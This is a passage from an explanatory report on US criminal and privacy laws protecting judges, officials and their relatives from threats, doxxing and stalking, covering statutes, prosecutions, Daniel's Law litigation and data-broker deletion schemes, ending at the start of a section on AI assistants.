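| Kidnapping or murder | As under the general federal laws on these crimes |

Congress doubled the maximum prison terms for threats in 2002. As a result, threatening to hit a judge's son can bring up to six years in prison, while trying to hit him and missing has a one-year maximum. David DePape received a 30-year federal sentence for the attack at the Pelosi home, the maximum for assault with a weapon.

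### Publishing an address: § 119

Section 119, enacted in 2008, makes it a crime to knowingly publish "restricted personal information" about a federal official or a member of the official's immediate family. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines this as a Social Security number, home address, home or mobile phone number, personal email address or home fax number. The section also protects jurors, witnesses and informants in federal cases, but it protects state and local officers only if someone publishes their details because they helped with a federal criminal investigation.

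Prosecutors must also prove that the publisher either intended to threaten, intimidate or incite violence against the official or a relative, or intended and knew that other people would use the information to do so. A reporter who prints a judge's address in an article about a property dispute, with no such purpose, does not break this law. The maximum sentence is five years.

Prosecutors rarely bring federal doxxing charges. *LA feds ramp up use of 'doxxing' charges*, an early 2026 Los Angeles Times article by Queally, reported that court records showed only five cases since Donald Trump's re-election, all in Los Angeles.

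At least one more case has followed. In May 2026, Kyle Edwards pleaded guilty in North Carolina to posting a Supreme Court justice's home address in 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Man Pleads Guilty to “Doxxing” Home Address*, he also wrote that justices should "think again" if they thought their families were safe. The court had not yet set a sentencing date.

In an unusual Los Angeles case, an ICE lawyer apparently became a target because of her mother. Gregory Curcio posted the lawyer's home address on Facebook in February 2025 and told people to swat her. She had never met him, but he had lived in her mother's apartment building and had harassed her mother for years, according to *Judge Sentences Santa Monica Man to Prison for Doxxing ICE Lawyer* (2026). He pleaded guilty and was sentenced in August 2026 to two years and three months in prison.

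In another Los Angeles case, in August 2025, three women followed an immigration officer to his home and livestreamed the confrontation while his wife and two of his children were nearby. Someone shouted an address on the livestream, but it belonged to a house a few doors away, so prosecutors dropped the § 119 charge. The jury then acquitted all three of conspiring to publish the officer's details. A defence lawyer told Queally that the trial itself put the officer's address and his wife's name into the public record.

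### The federal stalking law

The same jury convicted two of the women of stalking. The federal stalking law, 18 U.S.C. § 2261A, protects anyone, whatever their job. It applies to someone who intends to harass, intimidate or injure a person and, for example, repeatedly uses the internet or the mail to do it. The conduct must make the victim reasonably fear death or serious injury to themselves or a close relative, or must cause or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

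One of the defence lawyers called the stalking law "vague" and said a charge under it is much easier to prove than one under § 119. Both women said they thought they were following the officer to an immigration raid, and they planned to challenge their convictions. The Justice Department's *Riverside and Colorado Women Found Guilty* calls them "agitators" who had traumatised the officer's family. The stalking law's breadth makes it useful to the families of journalists and celebrities, but also easier to use against protesters.

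### What counts as a threat after *Counterman*

The First Amendment protects a lot of frightening speech, but not true threats, which are statements expressing a serious intent to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the sender was at least reckless, meaning the sender consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the statement would be taken as a threat of violence.

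Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer over about two years. Colorado convicted him under a test that depended only on how a reasonable person would understand the messages. The Supreme Court rejected this test because people might hold back lawful speech for fear of going to prison over a misunderstanding, SCOTUSblog explains. The Court sent the case back to the state courts.

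Prosecutors now have to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the sender was aware of a substantial risk that people would read the message as a threat of violence, and sent it anyway. Suppose a man emails a judge's son, "Your family will pay for this ruling." If he realises that the son may well expect violence, he is reckless, even if he doesn't plan to hurt anyone. If that never occurs to him, the government can't punish the email as a threat, however frightened the son is.

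Seven justices agreed that Colorado's test was inadequate. Justice Barrett, in a dissent that Justice Thomas joined, objected that the decision gave true threats "preferential treatment", CBS News reported. Her view would make it easier to protect families, but it would also mean punishing some people who had no idea they were frightening anyone. The decision probably matters less for § 115 than for state laws like Colorado's, because § 115 already requires an intent to intimidate, interfere or retaliate.

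Insults, obvious exaggeration and most wishes that someone would die are not true threats. In 1969 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a young man who told a rally that, if the army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The email to a judge expressing hope that a terrorist would kill the judge's family is probably lawful too, because the sender did not suggest they would take part in the killing.

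In a current Minnesota case that tests this boundary, prosecutors charged Jeffrey Petersen with 20 counts over comments posted under news articles. One comment said that a federal judge must "have her life ENDED" and urged "Patriots" to do it. Another said that the writer could now use a powerful gun on four members of Congress. Petersen's lawyer argues that wishing for someone's death does not show a plan to kill, according to CBS News. This argument is stronger for the comment about the judge, because the gun comment was about what the writer would do himself. When a speaker urges others to be violent, the government usually has to prove that the speaker intended to cause imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed.

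### Three examples

Al Schmidt, the Philadelphia election official, got a message telling him to tell the truth or his three children would be fatally shot. If he had been a federal judge, this would have been a clear case under § 115. The message named his children, threatened to murder them and demanded an official act, and the sender almost certainly knew Schmidt would take it as a threat. The maximum sentence would have been ten years. But Schmidt worked for a city, so § 115 did not cover him, and prosecutors would have needed a state law or the general federal law against sending threats across state lines.

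Sending a pizza to a federal judge's house in the name of Daniel Anderl, a judge's murdered son, is harder to prosecute under § 115. Prosecutors would have to show that the delivery was a threat of violence, not just a cruel joke or a sign that the sender knew the address. Their best evidence of a threat is the name, because it reminds the judge of the murder. A delivery in the judge's own name would be much weaker evidence.

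Section 119 probably does not apply, because giving an address to a restaurant does not make the address public. Several deliveries to the same family might be stalking, but a single delivery probably would not, because stalking requires repeated conduct. No court appears to have ruled on whether a delivery in Daniel's name is a true threat, and nobody can test the question in court until the police identify a sender.

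Someone who posts a graduation photo of a judge's daughter and names the daughter's employer, without threatening her, has probably not broken any of these laws. § 119's list doesn't include a person's name, photo or employer. Repeated posts could lead to a stalking charge if the poster intended to harass her, but the poster would have a strong free-speech defence if the posts discussed a public controversy. If the post contains a false accusation, she could sue for defamation.

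A photo and the name of an employer may be enough for a stranger to find an official's relative at work, but § 119 covers neither. Adding them to the statute's list of protected information would be risky, because reporters sometimes have good reason to name a relative's employer and would then depend entirely on prosecutors' judgment of their intent. Congress could instead add only the details that help someone find a relative in person, such as a daily schedule or a child's school.

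### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors have often charged people who threaten officials' relatives under the general law on interstate threats instead of § 115. In March 2025, Michael Mahoney, a Massachusetts man, phoned a relative of a prominent federal official and screamed that he would murder the relative, the relative's spouse and the official. He pleaded guilty and received two years of supervised release, including three months of home detention, and a $5,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Cape Cod Man Sentenced for Threatening a Federal Official and their Relatives* (2026).

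The general law was probably simpler to use. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he was reacting to the official's work, and the relative's spouse might not have counted as the official's immediate family.

Justin Gaglio, also of Massachusetts, sent an elected official more than 80 messages through the official's website. He threatened to murder the official's whole family and named the spouse and grandchild, Boston 25 News reported. He was sentenced to two years in prison (Justice Department, *Lynn Man Sentenced to Two Years in Prison*, 2025).

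Edwin Guerrero received a far longer sentence in September 2026, nine years and 11 months, for antisemitic threats he posted against Randy Fine and Fine's two young sons over six days in August 2024. One post suggested he was travelling to their county and included a picture of someone who appeared to be holding a gun, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Edwin Guerrero sentenced for antisemitic threats against Rep. Randy Fine*. Fine, now a member of Congress, was a Florida state legislator at the time, so § 115 would not have covered his sons.

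All three men threatened to kill members of a politician's or official's family, but their sentences ranged from home detention to almost ten years. Guerrero's threats were more specific than Mahoney's call and went on for longer, and the judge found that hatred had motivated them. Differences in criminal history might also explain some of the variation in sentences.

Threats against judges themselves have also led to long sentences. A Dallas man got 17 and a half years for mailing threats to federal judges, along with white powder meant to look like a biological weapon, according to *Dallas man sentenced to over 17 years for threats to federal judges* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026). A Minnesota man who wrote "How to Kill a Federal Judge" got six and a half years for mailing threats and threatening to murder a judge, CBS News reports in *Minnesota man who wrote "How to Kill a Federal Judge" sentenced*.

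The outcomes of some cases that mention families are harder to trace. Tampa Free Press' *Illinois Man Detained For Threatening Federal Judge In Florida* reports that an Illinois man faced charges in 2025 of threatening to kidnap and injure a Florida federal judge and the judge's family. The wording of the charges matches § 115. Seth Jason pleaded guilty in December 2025 in the case over threats to Marjorie Taylor Greene and her family, and the court scheduled his sentencing for June 2026. Greene told CBS News that the wait is frightening because a defendant who has admitted the threats may go home until his prison term begins.

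### How many threats lead to charges

Nobody appears to publish the number of threats to judges that lead to prosecution. The U.S. Marshals Service told Bloomberg Law in about 2023 that it does not track this number.

CBS News found 12 prosecutions over threats to judges for 2025, equal to about 2% of the 564 threats the Marshals counted for fiscal 2025. The share of threats that led to prosecution is probably higher. CBS News searched for charges under the laws on threats to presidents and on threatening communications, so it may have missed people whom prosecutors charged only under § 115. One defendant can also be responsible for many threats. The comments in the Petersen case targeted a Supreme Court justice and seven other federal judges, so the Marshals might count them as eight threats, while CBS News would count one prosecution.

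For § 115 itself, TRAC lists 88 prosecutions and 52 convictions in the first half of fiscal 2026. Some of the convictions presumably come from cases that began earlier, so 52 out of 88 is not a conviction rate. The figures also combine threats with attacks, and cases involving officials with cases involving their relatives.

The prosecution rate for threats against Congress looks even lower. CBS News found 21 prosecutions in 2025 for threats to members, about one for every 700 of the 14,938 cases the Capitol Police investigated. Many of those cases probably involved lawful statements, so most of the gap may not reflect a failure to prosecute. But Representative Eric Swalwell complained that prosecutors had declined to charge people who threatened him, including a caller who talked of hunting him down and throwing him off the Golden Gate Bridge.

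### Who has to rely on general law

Sections 115 and 119 mostly do not cover state and local judges and court officers. WLRN reported that state law determines how police respond to threats against these officials. The Florida man who ordered food to two state judges' homes, for example, faced two felony counts of fraudulently using their personal information. Florida's Supreme Court moved his case out of the judges' circuit, according to Hoodline.

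General federal law sometimes covers threats against state officials. A Florida prisoner who mailed threats to state judges received three years and five months in federal prison, according to the Justice Department's *Inmate Serving A 30-Year Sentence In Florida State Prison Sentenced*. Journalists, celebrities and their families also depend on general laws against threats and stalking, as the singer in the *Counterman* case did. These laws can carry heavy sentences, but local police may have less experience with such cases than the Marshals do.

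A bill in Congress, the Countering Threats and Attacks on Our Judges Act, would help state judges by funding a national centre to monitor threats, train court staff and assess security at courthouses and judges' homes. It would not create a new crime. The bill passed the Senate in November 2025 (Office of Sen. John Cornyn, *Cornyn, Coons, Colleagues’ Bill to Protect State and Local Judges Passes Senate*, 2025). The House version went to the Judiciary Committee in July 2025 and was still there in June 2026. Both will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the House acts first.

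Josh Blackman, a law professor, told Straight Arrow News that he doubted the bill would do much, because investigating threats is the FBI's job. A resource centre can't arrest anyone, but it could show whether the same sender had frightened judges' families in several states, which a local sheriff would struggle to discover.

Section 423.1 of Canada's Criminal Code makes it a crime to do anything intended to frighten a "justice system participant" in order to impede that person's work, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The term covers judges, prosecutors and jurors, as well as members of Parliament, provincial legislatures and municipal councils. The section also protects journalists, but only from people trying to stop them reporting on organised crime.

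Under this law, prosecutors would have to prove that someone who sent a pizza to a judge's daughter meant to frighten the judge and obstruct the judge's work, but not that the pizza was a threat of violence. Unlike § 115, the Canadian section does not cover pure revenge for a case that is over. An American version would face a serious First Amendment challenge if prosecutors used it against frightening speech that did not threaten violence.

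## Laws that remove home addresses from view

Some laws let officials demand that companies and government websites take down their home addresses. These laws try to make the addresses harder to find, while criminal law mostly deals with people who have already used an address to frighten or hurt someone. Illinois passed such a law for judges in 2012 and Texas followed in 2017, according to *Judicial Security in the Data Economy* (Ciolli, 2026), but most came after the murder of Judge Esther Salas's son in 2020.

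### How New Jersey's Daniel's Law works

New Jersey's governor signed Daniel's Law in November 2020, four months after the murder. It protects current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators. It also protects their immediate family members, but only if they live in the same household.

The law covers two details, a home address and an unlisted home phone number. Ciolli quotes the procedure:

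1. The official or relative, or someone acting for them, sends a written notice to whoever is disclosing the address and asks them to stop.
2. The recipient has 10 business days to take the address down. This applies to any person or business, not only to data brokers, but nobody has to do anything before a notice arrives.
3. If the address is still available after the deadline, the official or relative can sue. A court that finds a violation must award at least $1,000 for each one, plus reasonable legal costs. It must add punitive damages if the recipient wilfully or recklessly disregarded the law.

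The household rule leaves a large gap. A judge's son loses this protection when he moves out of his parents' home, although someone could still threaten him at his new address to put pressure on the judge.

#### Atlas and the mass lawsuits

In 2023 New Jersey changed the law to let people assign their claims, or transfer their right to sue, to someone else. A police officer with a $1,000 claim has little reason to sue a data company alone, but a business that collects thousands of such claims could make a lot of money.

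Atlas Data Privacy Corporation runs an online service that sends removal notices for people the law covers. New Jersey Globe's *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel’s Law imposes liability without proof of fault* reports that Atlas and several officers sued dozens of data brokers, property businesses and marketing companies for leaving addresses or phone numbers up after getting notices. Ciolli cites a count of as many as 100 lawsuits in one month. A company that missed the deadline for 10,000 Atlas clients would owe at least $10 million.

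Damages this large give companies a strong reason to answer notices promptly. A claims business could also profit from them by sending bulk notices to companies likely to miss the deadline, whether or not anyone would have used those companies to find a judge.

### The federal Anderl Act

Congress acted two years after New Jersey. It attached the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act to a defence bill, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022, according to U.S. Courts' *The Courts and Congress*.

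The Act protects federal judges, including retired ones, and their spouses, parents, siblings and children, wherever those relatives live. It also protects anyone the judge is raising and anyone else who lives in the judge's home. It therefore covers an unmarried partner who lives with the judge, while § 115 does not.

An early version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act of 2021* (2021), defined immediate family as a spouse, child, parent or other relative "whose permanent residence is the same" as the judge's. Courts could have read this to exclude adult children who live in other cities, as Judge Lasnik's two do. The final Act has no such condition.

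#### Which details the Act protects

The federal list is much longer than New Jersey's. It covers home addresses, including those of second homes, personal phone numbers and email addresses, full dates of birth, licence plates, and bank and identity numbers. It also covers the identities of children under 18, and where a judge or relative works or goes to school, along with their schedules and routes. It does not cover jobs with government agencies.

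The name of the nonprofit that employs Judge Boasberg's daughter is therefore protected, but the former Education Department job of Judge McConnell's daughter is not. Section 119, the criminal law on publishing officials' personal details, does not cover either one.

#### Who has to do what

Federal agencies must not display these details publicly and must remove them within 72 hours of a written request. Data brokers may not knowingly sell, trade, transfer or buy them. Any other person or business that receives a written request must take the details offline within 72 hours, check its own sites for other copies, and not pass them on. PolicyRisk's *Protecting Covered Information in Public Records* reproduces these provisions.

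State and county offices, which keep most property records, have no such duty. The Act only authorises grants to help them hide judges' details.

Sources disagree about what brokers must do before they get a request. While the bill was in Congress, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, pointed out that the ban on selling does not depend on a request, and said brokers would presumably have to clear their databases in advance (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Bill to conceal judges’ personal information raises First Amendment concerns*). Ciolli emphasises the word "knowingly" and describes a system in which a notice comes first.

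The difference matters most for relatives. A broker can easily get a list of federal judges, but it may not know that a nurse in Ohio is a judge's sister. Brokers sell lists of "possible relatives", so they could sometimes work this out, but a guess based on surnames and shared addresses hardly counts as knowledge. In practice, a relative who wants protection probably has to tell the broker about the relationship.

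#### Exceptions

The Act exempts details relevant to a news story, commentary or "other speech on a matter of public concern". It also exempts anything the judge has voluntarily put online since the law passed, and information that someone lawfully received from the federal government.

The public-concern exception is broad. After Judge James Robart blocked President Trump's travel ban in 2017, critics posted his home phone number and address, and he received 40,000 messages, 1,100 of them serious enough to investigate (Federal Bar Association's *Capitol Hill Day 2026 Resource Materials*, 2026). Today he could send each of those critics a removal request. Some would reply that they were commenting on a ruling of national importance, and a court would have to decide whether the address was relevant to the comment. An address usually wouldn't be relevant, but a relative's employer often could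 be. The Act therefore might not have protected Boasberg's daughter from the posts about her work.

The Act does not count several kinds of company as data brokers, including banks and the credit-reporting agencies that federal law already regulates. EPIC argued in 2022 that these exemptions would defeat the bill's purpose because they would exempt people-search sites such as Spokeo. This may overstate the problem, because people-search companies generally forbid the uses that the credit-reporting law regulates, and a company that has banned those uses for years would struggle to claim the exemption.

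#### Enforcement

Judges and their family members cannot sue under the Act. The director of the federal courts' administrative office, or the chief judge of certain specialised courts, must seek a court order against the company through the Justice Department. The family can get money only if the company then knowingly disobeys the order, and only for actual losses and legal costs. A family badly frightened by a pizza delivery it did not order may have no loss it can prove.

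This arrangement is awkward for judges who have ruled against the government, since they would need help from the department that represents it. Ciolli found no publicised lawsuit or other enforcement action in the Act's first three years, so it is unclear how the department would respond. The courts have instead relied on persuasion and paid help, including a contract with DeleteMe, a data-removal service.

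#### Who is left out

The Act does not cover state and local judges, who hear most American cases. It also omits immigration judges, Social Security judges and others who decide cases inside federal agencies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Left Out Judges Eye Protection* (2024), advocates had drafted language to add such judges. The Act does not protect journalists, celebrities or their families.

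### Copies in other states

Bloomberg Law reported that states and local governments had passed more than two dozen new laws for their own judges by December 2024. These laws vary a lot in strength. Rhode Island's, which took effect in January 2026, bars data brokers from selling the details of protected people and their immediate family. Families can seek a court order and legal costs (Workplace Privacy Report's *Rhode Island Takes Steps to Safeguard Judicial Officer Security*, 2025). That is a much smaller risk for a broker than the $1,000 per violation under New Jersey's law.

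West Virginia's 2021 law was harsher. Its Section E let officials sue anyone who disclosed their home address or unlisted phone number in circumstances where a reasonable person would expect harassment or harm. Officials did not have to send a notice first. The table compares the law with the two already described.

| | New Jersey | West Virginia, Section E | Federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives outside the official's home | No | Some, by Ciolli's summary of the law | Spouse, parents, siblings, children |
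| Details | Address, unlisted home phone | Address, unlisted phone | Ten categories, including school and employer |
| Time to comply after a notice | 10 business days | No notice needed | 72 hours |
| Who can sue | The person, or a company such as Atlas | The person | Court administrators, through the Justice Department |
| Minimum damages | $1,000 per violation | $1,000 per violation | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, under challenge | Unconstitutional | In force, apparently never enforced in court |

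The laws that threaten companies with automatic damages have produced the lawsuits, and those lawsuits have put the laws themselves in danger.

### The First Amendment dispute

The First Amendment usually protects people who publish true information they got lawfully. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court overturned damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. The Court said a state may punish such publication only to serve an interest "of the highest order". It also objected that the newspaper was held liable without any inquiry into whether it had behaved unreasonably.

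Protecting judges' families from murder is clearly an interest of that kind, and even courts that have ruled against these laws accept this. The courts disagree about how precisely a law must be tailored to that interest.

#### Kratovil and the police director's address

Charlie Kratovil, a journalist in New Brunswick, New Jersey, learned that the city's police director lived far away. He had lawfully obtained the director's exact address from a public record and wanted to be free to publish it. The director sent him a notice under Daniel's Law, and Kratovil went to court.

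In June 2025 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiff in *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*. It held that the law was narrowly tailored to protect officials from harm so that they could do their jobs without fear.

The decision does limited damage to journalism, because Kratovil could still report that the director lived in a distant town. Readers did not need the street and house number to judge whether that was a problem. But the case shows that New Jersey's law reaches well beyond data brokers. Ciolli writes that the law contains an exception for the news media, yet it did not protect a journalist who was reporting on a public official.

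#### The data brokers' appeal

The brokers Atlas sued have asked federal courts to strike down Daniel's Law entirely. In November 2024 a trial judge refused, after interpreting the law to make a company liable only if it was at least negligent. The brokers appealed to the Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, arguing that the judge had effectively rewritten the law, according to Law360's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp, et al v. We Inform LLC, et al*.

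New Jersey's Supreme Court, answering a question from the Third Circuit, held on 12 August 2026 that Daniel's Law "contains no mental state requirement" for actual damages (Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement*, 2026). The $1,000 minimum is part of the same provision. A company can therefore owe that amount just for missing the deadline, as Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that defends companies against Atlas, explains.

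The state court's reading makes it easier for Atlas to win individual lawsuits. It also makes the law harder for New Jersey to defend, because a company that loses a notice in a spam folder owes the same minimum as one that deliberately ignores it. According to Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*, First Amendment experts thought the reading had probably doomed the law, and the Third Circuit had already hinted that it could. The state attorney general's office, which is defending the law, said it disagreed with the reading (Klein Moynihan Turco's *Managing Partner David Klein Weighs In*).

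EPIC supports the law and criticises the brokers' strategy of bringing a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law rather than stop one unfair use of it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court made such challenges harder by requiring courts to consider the full range of a law's uses. This requirement could help New Jersey, because most uses of Daniel's Law probably involve companies that sell or display addresses, not reporters.

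In April 2026 a federal court in New Jersey upheld Daniel's Law as it applied to a Democratic fundraising company, even though applying it restricted political speech (Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit*, 2026). The ruling may not survive, because the state court later rejected the negligence requirement.

The Third Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. In the meantime, it has refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

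#### West Virginia's law falls

A retired West Virginia police officer brought class actions against several people-search and data companies under Section E. In August 2025 a federal trial judge found the section unconstitutional. The judge applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a law to serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. Section E failed because it allowed damages without any notice or any proof that the company knew it was doing wrong (Troutman Pepper Locke's *West Virginia’s Daniel’s Law Held Facially Unconstitutional*, 2025).

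The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for West Virginia and four other states, upheld this decision on 27 October 2026. It found that the law restricted speech based on its content and made brokers liable in too many circumstances. The court also said the law was notably different from those in more than a dozen other states, according to Smalley (2026) in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure*.

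The ruling doesn't bind the Third Circuit, and New Jersey's law has the notice requirement that West Virginia's lacked. But both laws impose damages without proof of fault. If the Third Circuit objects mainly to this, it might strike down the automatic damages but still let officials get court orders. New Jersey could also amend the law to require proof of negligence, which would probably save it but make mass claims harder to win.

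#### Are addresses speech?

Ciolli argues that courts should not apply strict scrutiny, because these laws regulate a trade in personal data and leave people free to criticise judges. Congress already limits what credit agencies, banks and hospitals can do with personal records. On this view, a database entry with a judge's address expresses no opinion, and the government restricts such entries because they lead to violence, not because it disagrees with them.

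The main obstacle is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to market their products to doctors. Ciolli argues that the Court objected to Vermont discriminating between speakers, by letting researchers but not marketers use the records, and did not hold that raw data is speech. But the Court also said, without deciding the question, that there was "a strong argument" that such records are speech, so lower courts have good reason to be cautious about treating addresses differently.

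Ciolli's argument works better for a law that stops brokers from selling addresses, which looks like regulation of a trade, than for one that applies to every "person". The broader law is harder to describe as trade regulation, especially when a police director can use it against a local reporter. Ciolli works for the chief justice of the US Virgin Islands, although he writes in a personal capacity.

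He defends Section E separately, by comparing the publication of an address when any reasonable person would expect harm to the publication of books that explain how to make drugs or carry out a contract killing. Courts have held people liable for such books. The comparison is strained because someone who writes a manual for killers knows its purpose, while a people-search site publishes millions of addresses and usually knows nothing about a particular family's enemies.

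#### Whether the laws hinder reporting

Some critics are more concerned about the federal Act's effect on reporters than on data brokers. The Act lets a judge ask websites to remove information about a spouse's employer, which can be essential for deciding whether the judge has a conflict of interest. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press accepts that the Act exempts news stories, but says the exemption will not help much if the sources reporters need have already disappeared.

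Fix the Court made a similar objection in 2020 and warned that watchdogs might censor themselves. Thomas Berry of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill well-intentioned but unconstitutional. West Virginia's law had no exemption for news reporting (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation*, 2026).

The critics have a strong case about employers. Public information about relatives' jobs can also protect judges. When posts that Elon Musk shared accused Judge Bates's wife of running a charity that depended on foreign aid, anyone could see from federal spending data that the charity had never received any. If the charity's name had been removed from public sources, the rumour would have been harder to disprove.

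Their argument is weaker for home addresses. Reporters sometimes need an address, for example to check whether an official lives in the district or owns property near a proposed development. But the federal Act leaves county records open unless local officials choose to close them, and a law could give accredited researchers and reporters access to closed records on condition that they do not publish the address. Congress could reduce the conflict by removing the names of adult relatives' employers from the list while keeping addresses, schools and daily routes.

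### Extending protection after June 2025

After Vance Boelter shot two Minnesota legislators and their spouses, officials in several states, including North Dakota and New Mexico, removed legislators' home addresses from official websites. Agencies can do this quickly because it requires no lawsuit and doesn't restrict anyone else's speech, but it does not remove copies that data brokers already hold.

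The U.S. Senate passed S. 2144, which would give members of Congress protection similar to that for judges. It defines family as a member's spouse, parents, siblings and children, plus anyone in the member's household, so it would cover an adult daughter in another state. The bill does not appear to have become law. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

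EPIC (2025) uses the Minnesota attack to argue for such laws and states that Boelter found the addresses on people-search sites. The published evidence makes this likely but does not prove it.

Protecting one group of officials at a time leaves out people who may face more danger. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that abusers have stalked, assaulted or murdered many women after buying their details from people-search sites. It is hard to justify giving a senator's brother a right to privacy that a woman hiding from a violent former husband lacks. Military personnel and state judges were also missing from the list of protected people.

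### California's deletion system

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets any resident use a single request to have their data deleted by every data broker registered with the state, more than 500 companies. The Act created a state website for these requests, called DROP, which opened in January 2026. From August 2026, brokers must check for new requests at least every 45 days, delete the person's data and keep deleting any they later collect. A broker that fails to comply can owe $200 a day for each request.

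This would help with two of the families' problems. Six relatives in California would file six requests instead of up to 120, and the duty to keep deleting is meant to stop listings from coming back.

A law that covers everyone, like California's, also lets relatives request removal without revealing that they are related to a public figure. Under the federal Act, a judge's sister who sends a removal request to 20 companies tells all of them that she is related to a judge. The Act requires online services to keep this information secure, but a leaked file of these requests would be especially useful to someone looking for targets.

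The system has a serious weakness: brokers may be able to keep home addresses that they took from property deeds, because California's definition of personal information excludes much of what is lawfully available from government records. A people-search company relied on this exemption when it turned down the California researcher described earlier. The system also excludes people who live outside California, so a Californian judge's brother in Nevada can't use it.

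Other general laws are moving slowly. New Jersey's data-broker law took effect in June 2026, but regulators will not make companies register until the spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*. Smalley reported on a bill in Congress, sponsored by Senator Bill Cassidy among others, that would let Americans ask all brokers to delete their data with one request. A newer bill from House Republicans would create a searchable national registry of brokers but would also override state privacy laws (The Record's *House Republicans unveil data privacy law*). If it overrode California's Delete Act, families there could have to contact brokers individually instead of making a single deletion request.

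Under universal deletion, lawyers serving court papers and people tracing lost relatives would find fewer addresses, whereas a law for judges affects only a few thousand households. But universal deletion would treat everyone alike, while the narrower laws look suspicious to courts and journalists partly because they hide information specifically about the officials the public has most reason to examine.

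### Whether the laws reduce attacks and harassment

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these laws reduces threats, deliveries or attacks. The Marshals counted 403 threats to federal judges in fiscal 2022, just before the Act, and 564 in fiscal 2025, but these counts can't show whether the Act worked. Controversial rulings and angrier politics could easily have raised the total even if the Act had helped, and many threats are emailed or phoned in to the courthouse, which doesn't require a home address.

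Unordered deliveries are a better test of whether addresses are hidden, since the sender must have an address. In fiscal 2025, which began almost two years after the Act, the Marshals investigated more than 100 such deliveries to the homes of federal judges and their families. More than 20 named Daniel Anderl as the customer, according to the Federal Bar Association. Senders could evidently still find these homes.

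Supporters of more funding sometimes use doubtful numbers. The Federal Bar Association says that the Marshals counted 197 threats in the first six weeks of 2026. The Marshals' table lists 347 from October 2025 to mid-June 2026, or about 41 a month. If 197 of those had come in six weeks, the other seven months would have averaged only about 21. The 197 fits much better as a total since the fiscal year began in October, which would be about 44 a month, so the association probably confused the calendar year with the fiscal year.

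#### Enrolment and removals

In December 2023, the number of judges enrolled in the judiciary's programme for reducing personal information online was about 60% of the number the Marshals protect. Relatives other than the 72 enrolled may also have some protection, because the Act lets a judge send a notice for the whole immediate family. Still, someone has to include a brother or an adult daughter in the request, and many may not know they can.

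Nobody outside the government seems to know how much data the programme has removed. In April 2025, Fix the Court asked the U.S. Marshals Service how many judges were enrolled at the end of fiscal 2024, and how many items the programme had removed from the internet each year in each of the Act's ten categories. The Service's first reply, in February 2026, provided neither figure. Removal counts by category would show whether the programme had removed any information about relatives' schools and employers, though not how many addresses a stranger could still find.

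#### Why the deliveries continued

The most obvious explanation is that local governments still publish the addresses. The Federal Bar Association describes one government website that shows a judge's address and, with one more click, the floor plan of the house. Congress first funded the grants to states and counties in fiscal 2026, more than three years after it authorised them. The association expects the $7.5 million to cover a small number of applicants and has asked for another $10 million.

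A second problem is that anyone who saved a family's address before the Act can keep using it for as long as the family lives there. A family that moves after enrolling and keeps the new house out of public records might benefit much more than one that stays, but few families would move for this reason alone.

Weak enforcement may also play a part. A broker that ignores a federal judge's request faces no penalty until the Justice Department wins a court order and shows that the broker violated it. Enforcement should be less of a problem in New Jersey, where damages are automatic. If judges' addresses proved much harder to find there than in states without such a law, that would be good evidence that penalties work.

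Adult relatives in separate homes are the hardest to protect under either approach. The federal Act covers them, but few have enrolled, and a broker may not know who they are. New Jersey's law excludes them. Whoever sent the pizzas to Lasnik's children could therefore have found their addresses in ordinary listings without any company breaking the law.

#### What partial removal can still do

Lanterman (2023), a security specialist, responds to the objection that the federal Act gives judges a false sense of security. He agrees that nobody can fully erase themselves from the internet, but thinks making addresses harder to find still has value. Both points seem right. The Act could do harm if a family believed nobody could find their house and stopped checking who was at the door.

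Removing an address from only some sources should work best against people who won't search for long. According to an FBI affidavit cited by the Federal Bar Association, the person who travelled to Justice Kavanaugh's home with a pistol in 2022 had found the address online. Someone that determined might have found the home even if the address had been taken offline, since protesters had already gathered outside.

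States adopted their address-removal laws in different years, so researchers could test whether the laws protect judges by comparing threats before and after each law with threats in states that had none. They would need reliable records of threats to state judges, which few states keep. A cheaper study could recruit judges' adult children, the relatives who are hardest to guard, and measure how long trained searchers take to find their homes before and after a removal request. This would show whether the laws achieve their immediate aim of making those homes harder to find, but not whether fewer people turn up at the door.

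## How AI assistants handle requests about relatives

Address-removal laws apply to whoever publishes an address. If the address stays online anyway, an AI assistant with web search can probably find it. Whether the assistant shares it depends on how its maker trained it and what filters the maker added.

### What OpenAI's rules require

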